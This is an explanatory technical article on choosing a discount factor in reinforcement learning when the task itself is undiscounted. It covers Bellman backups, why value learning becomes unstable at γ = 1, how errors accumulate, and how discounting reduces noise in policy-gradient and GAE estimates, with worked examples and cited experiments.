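# Choosing a discount factor in reinforcement learning when the task itself is undiscounted

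## Undiscounted tasks and discounted training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to take sequences of actions. After each action, the program receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Most reinforcement learning algorithms, however, use a weighted sum in which a reward's weight shrinks with every step of delay. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), sets how fast the weight shrinks. With γ = 0.99, each further step of delay reduces the weight by 1%.

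Many tasks do not discount later rewards. A point scored late in a video game counts as much as an early one, and a correct answer to a mathematics problem is correct however many steps it took. A designer who trains on such a task with γ below 1 optimizes an objective that differs, sometimes slightly and sometimes badly, from the one used to judge the result.

### States, policies and values

The standard model of these tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. At each step, the learning program, or agent, observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state.

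A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself with reward 0, so the same formulas cover both tasks that end and tasks that continue forever.

A robot in a corridor can leave by either of two exits. The exit one move to its left is worth 1 point, and the exit ten moves to its right is worth 2. All other moves earn 0, and the episode ends when the robot reaches either exit. The designer wants the robot to earn as many points as it can and does not care how long it takes.

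The return from time t is the weighted sum of the rewards from then on:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

At γ = 1 the discounted return equals the undiscounted return, which is 1 for walking left and 2 for walking right. At γ = 0.9 walking left still returns 1, because its reward comes on the first move. The reward for walking right comes on the tenth move, where the weight is 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, so walking right returns only 0.77. Walking left is now the best policy, although the corridor is the same. At γ = 0.99 walking right returns 1.83 and is best again.

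The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. It is an expectation because both the policy and the environment may be random. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. The advantage of the action, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

The return can be written recursively as G_t = r_t + γ·G_{t+1}, so the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation, and an update that uses it to set a state's value is called a Bellman backup. If the robot always walks right and γ = 0.9, the cell next to the right exit has value 2, the cell before it has value 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, the one before that has value 1.62, and so on down to 0.77 at the start.

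When searching for the best policy rather than evaluating a given one, the backup takes the maximum over the next actions. Q-learning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) presents as one of the simplest and most popular value-based algorithms, moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions there. The true Q of the next state is unknown during learning, so the algorithm uses its own current estimate in the training target, which is called bootstrapping.

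### Ways to specify a task without a discount

The specification is the objective the designer wants maximised and uses to judge the finished policy. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sorts MDPs by horizon into finite-horizon, episodic, discounted and average-reward. Only discounted MDPs need a γ below 1, so the other three types each give an undiscounted specification. The probability of success is a special case of total reward, but it deserves separate treatment because discounting affects it in a particular way.

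**A sum over a fixed number of steps.** If the task lasts exactly H steps and no reward is larger than R in size, the total cannot exceed H·R, so it is always finite. Murphy notes that γ can be 1 here, since the lifetime is known in advance. But the best action may depend on the time left. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives the example of basketball, where a shot from beyond half court is optimal only in the final seconds. The policy therefore needs access to the time step, which the designer can provide by making it part of the state.

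When the objective is **total reward until termination**, the episode length varies, and a limit on the size of each reward no longer guarantees a finite sum. If a pad in the corridor gives a reward of 0.1 for every step the robot stands on it, a robot that never leaves collects an infinite total. A second pad that gives 0.2 per step also produces an infinite total, so total reward cannot rank staying on one pad above staying on the other.

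*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) gives a condition that rules this out. For every policy and every starting state, the expected sums of the positive rewards and of the negative rewards must both be finite. If both were infinite, the total would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Lee and Ryu prove that under this condition, any state to which a policy keeps returning forever must have an expected reward of zero, so a policy can earn nonzero expected reward only in states it eventually stops visiting.

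Older models make different assumptions. The stochastic shortest path model has a single terminal state and assumes at least one proper policy, meaning a policy that reaches the terminal state with probability 1 from every state. If the robot loses 1 point per move, a policy of pacing back and forth forever has a total reward of minus infinity. This violates Lee and Ryu's condition but causes no problem in the shortest path model, because a proper policy exists and does better. The "negative" model allows no positive rewards and assumes that some policy has a finite total. The "positive" model assumes that positive rewards have finite sums and that every state has at least one action whose reward is not negative. Training a language model with one finite reward at the end of each answer automatically meets Lee and Ryu's condition.

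If the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, the undiscounted return of an episode is either 1 or 0, and its expected value is the probability of success. This expected value lies between 0 and 1 even if some episodes never end.

The effect of discounting on this objective depends on when the reward arrives. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that if the reward always arrives at the same step H, discounting multiplies every policy's score by the same constant and so doesn't change the ranking. If success ends the episode early, discounting can favour a faster policy over one that is more likely to succeed. Murphy gives figures for γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. A route that takes 5 steps and fails one time in ten is also worth 0.86, so it outranks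 a 17-step route that never fails.

The 2026 paper gives a sufficient condition for keeping this distortion small. If episodes last at most H steps and γ ≥ (1−ξ)^(1/H), the discounted return differs from the true success probability by at most ξ for every policy. For H = 1,000 and a tolerance of one percentage point (ξ = 0.01), the condition requires γ to be at least about 0.99999.

**Long-run average reward.** For tasks that never end, such as traffic control, the designer can divide the total reward over T steps by T and let T grow without limit. Dewanto and Gallagher note that this average is always finite in a finite MDP with bounded rewards. It ranks the two pads correctly, at 0.1 and 0.2 per step. It doesn't help in the original corridor, because a terminal state pays 0 forever and every policy that reaches an exit averages 0. In general, rewards received only finitely many times don't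 affect the average.

### How fast the weights shrink

The effective horizon of a discount factor γ is 1/(1−γ), the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, and is roughly how many steps ahead a discounted learner takes into account. The half-life, ln(0.5)/ln(γ), is the number of steps after which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight on a reward 1,000 steps away |
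|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 6,931 | 0.90 |

A small change in γ can greatly change how much distant rewards count. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the weight on a reward 1,000 steps away by more than 8,000.

For γ near 1, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond the effective horizon, so the horizon is a scale rather than a cut-off. By Dewanto and Gallagher's exact bound, ignoring everything after step τ changes the return by at most γ^τ·R/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, an error below 0.01 requires keeping 917 steps, about nine effective horizons. At τ = 0, the same formula shows that no discounted return can exceed R/(1−γ), so discounted returns are always finite.

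The horizon in real time also depends on how often the system acts. In Murphy's example, a system acts every 0.1 seconds, so γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of 2 seconds. If the designer doubles the action rate without changing γ, the horizon in seconds halves.

Some researchers reject discounting for particular problems because of this built-in timescale. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026), for example, replaces the discounted objective with average reward for agents that should visit as wide a range of states as possible.

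Agents have commonly been trained with a horizon that doesn't match the length of the task. In *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021) described how control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo were usually set up at the time. Training used γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps, while evaluation summed the undiscounted rewards over 1,000 steps. They reported that the obvious remedy, raising γ to 0.999 or more, rarely worked well.

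### Discounting as a chance of stopping

There is another way to read γ that involves no shrinking weights at all. Suppose that after each step the episode ends with probability 1−γ, whatever the state and whatever the agent does. The episode is still running at step k with probability γ^k, so the reward at step k contributes γ^k times its expected size to the expected total. Adding these up gives

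expected plain sum with random ending = E[r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …],

which is the discounted return of the task without the random ending. The two objectives are equal for every policy, so they have the same optimal policies. Dewanto and Gallagher trace the identity to Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on MDPs.

In the corridor at γ = 0.9, the robot now faces a 10% risk of shutdown after every move. It survives to make the tenth move with probability 0.39, and its expected score for walking right is 0.77, as before. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) steps, is the robot's average lifetime under this risk. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) accordingly classes discounted problems among those that end, although they are commonly called infinite.

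This interpretation makes it easier to judge whether a given γ suits a task. Training with γ = 0.99 on a 1,000-step task amounts to training on a version of the task in which about one episode in 23,000 reaches the last step.

The idea also applies when the risk of ending varies from step to step. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) weights step h by the probability that the episode lasts at least h steps. If an episode always lasts exactly 1,000 steps, each of those steps has weight 1 and later steps have weight 0. No single γ produces these weights, because its powers either shrink before step 1,000 or stay positive after it. Dewanto and Gallagher add that a constant risk is a poor model when the chance of ending depends on the agent's actions, as it does for a robot that can fall over.

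### A discount in the goal and a discount in the algorithm

Discounting is sometimes part of the task's goal. Money received later is worth less when the interest rate is positive, and γ then corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step. (Economists call this the discount rate, but many reinforcement learning practitioners use that term for γ.) Discounting can also represent a real risk that the task will end, for example because an engine fails or someone switches the machine off. Dewanto and Gallagher call such discounting inherent, as opposed to artificial discounting, where γ is part of the solution method.

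Inherent discounts tend to be very mild per step. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an industrial process with hourly steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. This gives γ ≈ 0.999998, an effective horizon of about 56 years. For the same process, a γ of 0.99 would mean an expected lifetime of about four days. If the training environment already simulates breakdowns, the undiscounted return accounts for them, so adding a γ counts the risk twice.

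The usual notation makes it easy to confuse the task's discount with the training discount, which is the γ inside the learning algorithm. François-Lavet and colleagues define an MDP with γ as its fifth component, restricted to values below 1, which makes the discount look like a property of the environment. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, leaves γ out of the MDP and introduces it with the objective. According to Zhao, the discount should ideally come from the task, but in complicated tasks with neural networks, a lower γ generally gives much more stable performance than γ = 1, even when the objective has no discount. In the tasks considered here, the task's γ is 1, so any lower training discount is a choice about method.

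Dewanto and Gallagher name two benefits of that choice for learning. Repeated Bellman backups with γ below 1 are certain to converge when the learner stores a separate value for every state, and estimates of how to improve the policy become less noisy. However, the finished policy may be less faithful to the specification. In the corridor, it loses no points at γ = 0.99 and half the available points at γ = 0.9.

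## Why value learning becomes unstable without a discount

### What a discount below 1 guarantees

One property of the Bellman backup guarantees that repeated backups converge. Suppose a learner stores a separate value for every state and starts from guesses that may all be wrong. In one sweep, it applies the backup to every state.

If two sets of guesses differ by at most d in any state, they differ by at most γ·d after one sweep. The backup averages over possible next states, which cannot make the largest difference exceed d. It then picks the best action, and the maximum of several numbers cannot change by more than d if none of the numbers does. Finally, it multiplies by γ, which changes the bound from d to γ·d.

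Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. A sweep can leave only one set of values unchanged, because it moves any two different sets closer together, which is impossible if neither changes. From any starting guess, the largest error after k sweeps is at most γ^k times the original. Cutting the error by a factor of ten takes at most 230 sweeps at γ = 0.99, about 2,300 at 0.999 and about 23,000 at 0.9999.

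At γ = 1, the same argument shows only that the largest error does not grow. It may never shrink.

### Waiting or finishing

A task with a single state can show the failure. The agent can wait, which earns 0 and changes nothing, or finish, which earns 1 and ends the episode. The highest possible total reward is 1. The Bellman equation is V = max(γ·V, 1), where γ·V is the value of waiting and 1 is the value of finishing.

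At γ = 1, this becomes V = max(V, 1), and every number from 1 upwards solves it. If the learner starts with a guess of 5, the backup returns max(5, 1) = 5, so further sweeps never correct it. An agent acting on this guess compares 5 for waiting with 1 for finishing, so it waits forever and earns nothing. (A starting guess of 0 works, since the first sweep raises it to 1.) At γ = 0.99, the guess of 5 shrinks by 1% per sweep and reaches the correct value of 1 after 161 sweeps, compared with 1,609 sweeps at γ = 0.999.

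Even with the correct value, V = 1, waiting and finishing are both worth 1, because an agent that waits now can still finish later. An agent that breaks this tie by waiting will do so every time and never finish.

Lee and Ryu give an example of this kind in which the agent can stay in a state or move on, and moving on is optimal and worth 1. Staying forever earns nothing, but the optimal Q-function also gives staying a value of 1, because it measures the return from staying once and then acting optimally. A policy that always takes an action with the highest optimal Q can therefore be a bad policy. The example satisfies their condition that all expected sums of rewards are finite, so that condition doesn't prevent the problem. So value iteration (repeated sweeps of the backup) and Q-learning may fail to produce an optimal policy even when they approximate the optimal Q-function well. With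 γ = 0.99 in the wait-or-finish task, waiting is worth 0.99 and the tie disappears.

The same ambiguity arises with costs. If finishing costs 1 and waiting is free, the cost J satisfies J = min(J, 1), which every number from 0 to 1 solves. The solution 0 is the cost of waiting forever, and 1 is the cost of finishing. Bertsekas (2017), in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, proves that for undiscounted problems with nonnegative costs, the smallest solution within a suitable class of functions is the optimal cost over all policies, and the largest is the optimal cost over policies that terminate. Value iteration may converge to either one, depending on the starting guess, so a designer who needs the task finished could end up with the values of a policy that never finishes it.

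*Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) shows that the optimal cost may not satisfy Bellman's equation when the task contains loops whose total cost is zero or negative.

### Tasks that end

Instability can also be avoided without discounting. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis extended the undiscounted theory to finite tasks with both positive and negative costs. Their results require that at least one policy be proper and that every improper policy have a total reward of minus infinity from some state.

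The wait-or-finish task violates the second condition because waiting forever incurs no penalty. A penalty of 0.01 per wait fixes this. The equation V = max(V − 0.01, 1) has the single solution V = 1, and an initial guess of 5 falls by 0.01 per sweep until it reaches 1 after 400 sweeps. Waiting is now worth 0.99 and finishing is worth 1, so the two actions no longer tie. However, the penalty changes the task specification, and in a larger task it could make a fast, poor policy preferable to a slow, good one.

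The repaired backup is still not a contraction, because guesses of 5 and 4 both fall by 0.01 and stay 1 apart. As *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) explains, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved that value iteration still converges under their conditions. The learner loses only the guarantee that each sweep removes a fixed fraction of the error.

*Affine Monotonic and Risk-Sensitive Models in Dynamic Programming* (2016) states the classical result that, if every policy is proper, all the backups contract in one common weighted norm even without a discount. A suitable weight for state s is w(s), the longest expected time to termination from s under any policy. Let W be the largest of these weights. After any action in s, the expected time left is at most w(s) − 1. If the error in every state s is at most d·w(s), one sweep lowers the bound for s to d·(w(s) − 1),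 which is at most (1 − 1/W)·d·w(s).

The longest expected episode length W therefore determines the contraction rate, as the effective horizon does in a discounted task. If no policy's episodes last more than 100 steps on average, the value update contracts by a factor of 0.99 per sweep without a discount.

A task with a fixed number of steps H is a simple case. The course notes *Stochastic shortest path problems* convert it into a shortest path problem by adding the step number to the state. The value at each step then depends only on values at the next step, and the value at the last step depends on no other estimate, so H sweeps make them all exact. In a 1,000-step version of wait-or-finish, 1,000 sweeps are enough to correct a wrong initial estimate of 5 in every state. Ties between waiting and finishing are also harmless, because on the final step waiting is worth 0 and finishing is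 worth 1.

Q-learning, which updates from individual sampled transitions, has similar guarantees. According to *Stochastic Shortest Path Games and Q-Learning* (2014), these rest on theorems that John Tsitsiklis published in 1994. Q-learning converges at γ = 1 if the backup is a contraction, or if the backup never enlarges the largest error and the learner's estimates stay bounded. Yu and Bertsekas analysed boundedness for single-agent shortest path problems in 2013, and the 2014 paper extended the proof to two-player games. These theorems assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action, and a learner that keeps revisiting all of them. A neural network trained on limited experience meets neither assumption.

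### How errors add up

With a neural network, each backup is slightly wrong. Suppose every sweep adds an error of at most ε to each state's value. In the long run, the accumulated error e satisfies e ≤ γ·e + ε, so it is at most ε/(1−γ).

Choosing actions magnifies the error again. If the values are wrong by up to δ, a learner that looks one step ahead can overrate one action by γδ and underrate another by γδ, so it may choose an action 2γδ worse than the best. Making that mistake at every step reduces the discounted return by up to 2γδ/(1−γ). Substituting δ = ε/(1−γ) gives a worst-case loss of 2γε/(1−γ)². The table uses ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1.

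| γ | Largest value error | Bound on the policy's loss | Largest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 198 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 19,980 | 1,000 |

At γ = 0.99, the bound already exceeds the largest return the agent could lose, so it guarantees nothing. Real learners usually do much better, because the bound is for the worst case, in which the errors do as much harm as possible at every step. At γ = 1, both bounds are infinite.

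In tasks that end, the length of the episode takes the place of 1/(1−γ). If each backup adds an error of at most ε, a chain of D backups adds at most Dε. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) uses this rule to compare algorithms. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives an undiscounted bound on the total reward that the final policy loses, proportional to the longest possible episode times the square root of the average squared Bellman error. If the agent can go round a loop forever, the longest episode is infinite and the bound is useless.

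*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that on a single deterministic trajectory with γ = 1, the value error at any step exactly equals the sum of the Bellman residuals from that step to the end. The Bellman residual of a step is its stored value minus the sum of the reward and the next stored value.

How fast this sum grows depends on the signs of the residuals. If they are independent and positive as often as negative, they partly cancel, and the typical error grows with the square root of the number of steps. If they all have the same sign, the error grows in proportion to the number of steps. With residuals of size 0.01 over 4,096 steps, the error at the start is about 0.64 for independent residuals and 41 for residuals of the same sign. The training loss (the mean squared residual) is 0.0001 in both cases, so a low loss is weak evidence that the values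 are right.

Residuals can easily share a sign. For example, if every reward is negative and the network's outputs shrink towards zero, every residual is positive. A discount of 0.99 weights the residual k steps ahead by 0.99^k, which limits the same two errors to about 0.07 and 1. Xu and colleagues write that the discount limits the accumulation to its effective horizon but does not remove it.

### Large values and small differences

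In a task that never ends, the values of all states share a large common term, the policy's mean reward per step divided by 1−γ. A policy that averages 1 point per step has values near 100 at γ = 0.99 and near 10,000 at γ = 0.9999. But the learner chooses actions by comparing their values, and the differences may be about 1 in both cases. An error of 0.1% in the values is about 0.1 at γ = 0.99 but about 10 at γ = 0.9999, ten times the difference between actions. Reward centering removes the common term by subtracting the mean reward from every reward.

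When the only reward is at a distant goal, the differences in value between actions can become too small to learn. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) note in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* that with γ below 1, the advantage of any single action in this setting decays exponentially with the distance to the goal.

A discount factor too close to 1 also hides the difference. If the goal is worth 1 and is d steps away, wasting one step lowers the return by γ^(d−1)·(1−γ). For d = 1,000, that loss is 0.0000004 at γ = 0.99, 0.0004 at γ = 0.999 and 0.00009 at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 1 it is exactly 0, which produces the tie in the wait-or-finish task. The loss is largest when the effective horizon equals the distance to the goal.

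### How deep value learning compounds its errors

A one-step backup moves information back one step, so a reward on the thousandth step cannot affect the value of the first state before the thousandth sweep. Deep Q-learning commonly computes its targets from a second copy of the network that lags behind the first, which adds further delay. Until the real reward reaches them, the values of early states depend on the untrained network's arbitrary outputs for later states. At γ = 0.9, an arbitrary output 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.00003 in the starting value. The weight rises to 0.37 at γ = 0.99 and to 1 at γ = 1.

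Taking the maximum over actions biases value estimates upward. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is +1 three times out of four, so its average is 0.5. If this happens in every state, the biases add up to about 50 through bootstrapping at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, the sum keeps growing for as long as the episode lasts.

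A neural network also uses the same parameters for many states, so updating the value of one state changes the values of others, possibly including the one that supplied the target. In a textbook example, a single parameter w gives one state the value w and its successor the value 2w, and all rewards are 0. Updating the first state with step size α changes w to w·(1 + α(2γ − 1)). The correct value of w is 0, but for any γ above 0.5 these updates push w away from 0. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, 100 updates of the first state alone multiply w by more than 11,000.

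The example shows that a discount slightly below 1 does not guarantee stability once the learner uses function approximation. The contraction argument requires that updating one state not change the values of the others. The sources of error also reinforce each other, because the maximum selects values that are too high, bootstrapping passes them to earlier states, and the shared parameters can then raise the next targets. Each backup removes a fraction 1−γ of the inherited error, so at γ = 1 it removes none.

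### Measurements on long tasks

Xu and colleagues measured how errors grow on a "combination lock", a row of H states in which the correct action moves the agent forward and the other action sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1, so the true values are known. They trained one-step value learners on recorded data for a million updates. When the data contained only correct continuations, the error was three orders of magnitude larger at H = 4,096 than at H = 512.

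That is far more than the factor of 2.8 for random signs or 8 for shared signs that the formulas predict for residuals of constant size. The residuals must also have grown with the task, perhaps because a million updates were too few for the longest chain. Xu and colleagues set γ to only 0.99 or 0.995 in their main tests on simulated robots, where the maximum episode length ranged from 500 to 4,000 steps.

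*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) reports a test of whether the number of chained estimates causes the instability. The method splits a recorded path in half repeatedly, learns the values of the shortest pieces first, and uses them to build the values of longer pieces. For a path of 2,048 steps and targets that reach 64 steps ahead, an ordinary learner chains 31 estimates, while this method chains 5. On a combination lock task, the ordinary learner's error rose rapidly between H = 256 and H = 2,048, while the recursive method's error stayed relatively flat.

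In Jeon and Lee's experiments on a large maze with a simulated humanoid, training the long pieces before the short ones cut the success rate from 93% to 18%. Adding a maximum over possible splitting points did less harm, lowering average success on ten other tasks from 68% to 62%. They used a discount below 1 throughout, so their results concern the length of the chain and do not compare discounts.

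*Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2026) examines how the discount affects the training targets. When the network's estimate for a state k steps ahead changes, the current target changes in proportion to γ^k. For k = 32, this effect is 21.1 times as large at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9. The paper also calculates the largest step size at which learning stays stable in a simplified model of value predictions that share features. With the paper's settings for Atari video games, this step size was 11.6 times smaller at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.9. As γ approaches 1, it shrinks in proportion to 1−γ.

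They used this to design a learner with four networks, trained on the same experience with γ = 0.75, 0.917, 0.971 and 0.99. Each network passes its internal features to the one with the next longer horizon, but training the longer-horizon network cannot change the shorter-horizon one. Only the network with γ = 0.99 chooses actions, so the learner still acts to optimise the original objective.

Che and colleagues measured how much the targets moved by recomputing them for the same recorded play at 51 points during training, on 16 Atari games with four runs each. The targets of the three shorter-horizon networks drifted less than those of the corresponding networks in a version where all four networks used γ = 0.99. This held in all 64 pairs of runs, even after dividing the drift by the initial spread of the targets.

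The effect on scores was smaller. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, the system improved on a single-network baseline in 40 of 57 games, with a median gain of 0.049. Using γ = 0.99 for all four networks lowered the mean final score from 1.06 to 1.00. In simulated robot control, the system finished ahead in 465 of 720 paired runs, but it was behind on average during the first half of training. The highest discount factor in these experiments was 0.99, so moving targets are already a problem well below γ = 1.

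### Training at exactly 1

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, trained deep value learners with γ = 1. The learners control a genetic algorithm that searches for a hidden string of n bits, a test problem called OneMax. At each iteration, the learner observes how many bits are correct and chooses the algorithm's population size. The goal is to find the string with as few trial solutions as possible, and the reward is the gain in correct bits minus the number of trial solutions used. A good policy takes about 67 iterations for n = 50 and 150 for n = 100, so an effective horizon of 100 steps is long enough for n = 50 but too short for n = 100.

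The experiments used a double deep Q-network (DDQN), which chooses the best next action with one network and evaluates it with another to reduce overestimation of action values. Each setting had ten training runs of 500,000 steps. The experiments also tested a "shifted" reward, with a negative constant added to every reward to encourage exploration.

The table gives their results for n = 200. Runtime is the number of trial solutions per bit under the best policy found. The learning gap is the area between the learning curve and the performance of a policy derived from theory, so a small gap means training reached good policies early and kept them. The theory-derived policy has a runtime of 6.24, and the best known policy has a runtime of 5.61.

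| γ | Runtime, plain reward | Learning gap, plain reward | Runtime, shifted reward | Learning gap, shifted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.72 | 5.91 | 7.12 | 5.91 |
| 0.99 | 7.05 | 5.86 | 5.72 | 1.43 |
| 0.995 | 6.72 | 5.27 | 5.81 | 4.41 |
| 0.9998 | 5.88 | 3.53 | 5.90 | 5.57 |
| 1 | 5.86 | 3.53 | 5.90 | 5.61 |

With the plain reward, removing the discount improved both measures. It gave the best runtime at all four problem sizes from 50 to 300, and at n = 300 it cut the runtime from 8.62 (with γ = 0.99) to 6.03. This fits the theory of tasks that end, since each iteration uses up trial solutions and a time limit stops long runs.

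With the shifted reward, the learning gap at γ = 1 was almost four times the gap at γ = 0.99. Adding a constant b to every reward shifts the values in an endless task by b/(1−γ), which is 100·b at γ = 0.99 and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. In an episode that ends, the shift at γ = 1 is b times the expected number of steps left, which is finite but differs between states. This is consistent with the measurements at n = 100, where the size of the gradients rose steeply for every γ from 0.99 upwards but then levelled off near 3,000. Learning went well at γ = 0.99, so large gradients alone cannot explain the failure at γ = 1.

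On larger problems, the undiscounted learner was no longer ahead. At n = 2,000, its runtime with the plain reward was 7.19, worse than the theory-derived policy's 6.82, while the learner with the shifted reward and γ = 0.99 reached 6.66. Dividing the plain reward by n improved the undiscounted learner's runtime to 6.68, which suggests that the large values were part of the problem. But at n = 500, the same division worsened the runtime from 6.24 to 6.66, so reward scale is not the whole explanation.

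Nguyen and colleagues ran the same comparison with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm. With the plain reward at n = 300, removing the discount barely changed its runtime, which was 8.53 at γ = 0.99 and 8.49 at γ = 1. They attribute this to noise in the returns PPO uses to estimate its updates. At n = 100, the variance of the return among episodes of equal length stayed around 20 at γ = 0.99 but rose steeply with episode length at γ = 1.

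## Why policy gradients become noisy or ill-defined without a discount

### How later rewards add noise

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network, instead of deriving the policy from learned values. It estimates the gradient of the expected return with respect to θ, which is the direction that increases the expected return fastest, and takes a small step in that direction.

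Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, write the gradient of the undiscounted return as

g = E[Σ_t Ψ_t · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)].

The vector ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) points towards parameters that make the action at step t more probable, and Ψ_t is a score for what happened in the episode. The update makes the action more likely if Ψ_t is positive and less likely if it is negative.

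In the simplest version, the score is the total reward of the episode. But an action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the method can drop those without changing the average estimate. It can also subtract a baseline, a prediction of the return that depends on the state but not on the action. This doesn't change the average estimate either. The action probabilities always sum to 1, so giving every action the same score doesn't push the policy in any direction on average.

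The undiscounted return used to score an action includes every later reward, even those the action did not influence. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each reward carries independent noise with variance σ². The noise in the full return then has variance 1,000σ². A discount multiplies the noise k steps ahead by γ^k and its variance by γ^(2k), so the total variance is about σ²/(1−γ²), or about 50σ² at γ = 0.99. A baseline can't remove this noise because it can't be predicted from the current state.

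The full gradient estimate has one such term per step. If the noise does not depend on the actions and the vectors ∇ log π are similar in size, the variances of these terms add. Without a discount, the first step contributes 1,000 noise terms, the second 999, and so on down to 1, for a total of 500,500. At γ = 0.99 the total is about 47,800. Doubling the episode length roughly quadruples the undiscounted total but only about doubles the discounted one.

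This reduction helps only if an action's effect arrives soon enough. Suppose σ = 1 and one opening move earns 1 point more than another. Without a discount, the learner must try each move about 8,000 times for the measured difference to be twice its standard error. With γ = 0.99, it needs only about 400 tries of each if the extra point comes immediately. If the point comes 500 steps later, the discount shrinks it to 0.0066 points, and the learner needs more than 9 million tries. The discount reduces the number of tries only when the delay is shorter than about 149 steps, or one and a half effective horizons.

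Noise need not accumulate this way if the only reward comes at the end of the episode. A single reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has a variance of at most 0.25 regardless of episode length, although the gradient estimate still applies that reward to every action in the episode.

### Generalised advantage estimation

According to Schulman and colleagues, weighting the policy gradient by the advantage gives close to the lowest possible variance, but the learner has to estimate the advantage. In their method, generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the objective is still the undiscounted return, and γ is a parameter for reducing variance.

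To see what this costs, let χ(l) be the amount by which taking a particular action, rather than following the policy, changes the expected reward l steps later. The undiscounted advantage is χ(0) + χ(1) + χ(2) + …, and the discounted advantage is χ(0) + γ·χ(1) + γ²·χ(2) + …. The discount therefore removes most of any effect that arrives much later than 1/(1−γ) steps. If the effects of actions fade sooner than that, little is lost except noise. (GAE counts the delay from each action rather than from the start of the episode, so the result is not exactly the gradient of the discounted return.)

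GAE also uses a critic, a learned value function V. Its building block is the residual

δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

which measures how much better a step turned out than the critic predicted. The advantage estimate is a weighted sum of residuals,

Â_t = δ_t + γλ·δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²·δ_{t+2} + …,

where λ is a second number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the first residual remains, so the estimate relies on the critic for everything after the next reward. At λ = 1 the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves the observed discounted return minus V(s_t).

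The weights depend only on the product γλ, but γ also appears inside the residuals and determines what the critic learns to predict. A discount below 1 biases the gradient even with a perfect critic, whereas λ below 1 adds bias only if the critic is wrong.

In the corridor with two exits, suppose the robot keeps going right whenever its first move is to the right, and the critic is exact. With γ = 0.9, walking right is worth 0.77 and walking left is worth 1, so the update wrongly favours the left exit for every λ. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, the critic correctly gives the next cell on the right a value of 2, and the update favours the right exit by the full 1 point. But if the critic is untrained and outputs 0 everywhere, these same settings also give 0.77 for right and 1 for left.

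With an accurate critic, λ can remove most of the noise without a discount. Under the independent-noise assumption, the variance of the advantage estimate is about σ²/(1−(γλ)²). For λ = 0.95 this is 10.3σ² at γ = 1 and 8.7σ² at γ = 0.99, so discounting reduces the variance only slightly more. However, the critic has to learn from experience, and if its training targets are observed undiscounted returns, their noise has the full variance of 1,000σ².

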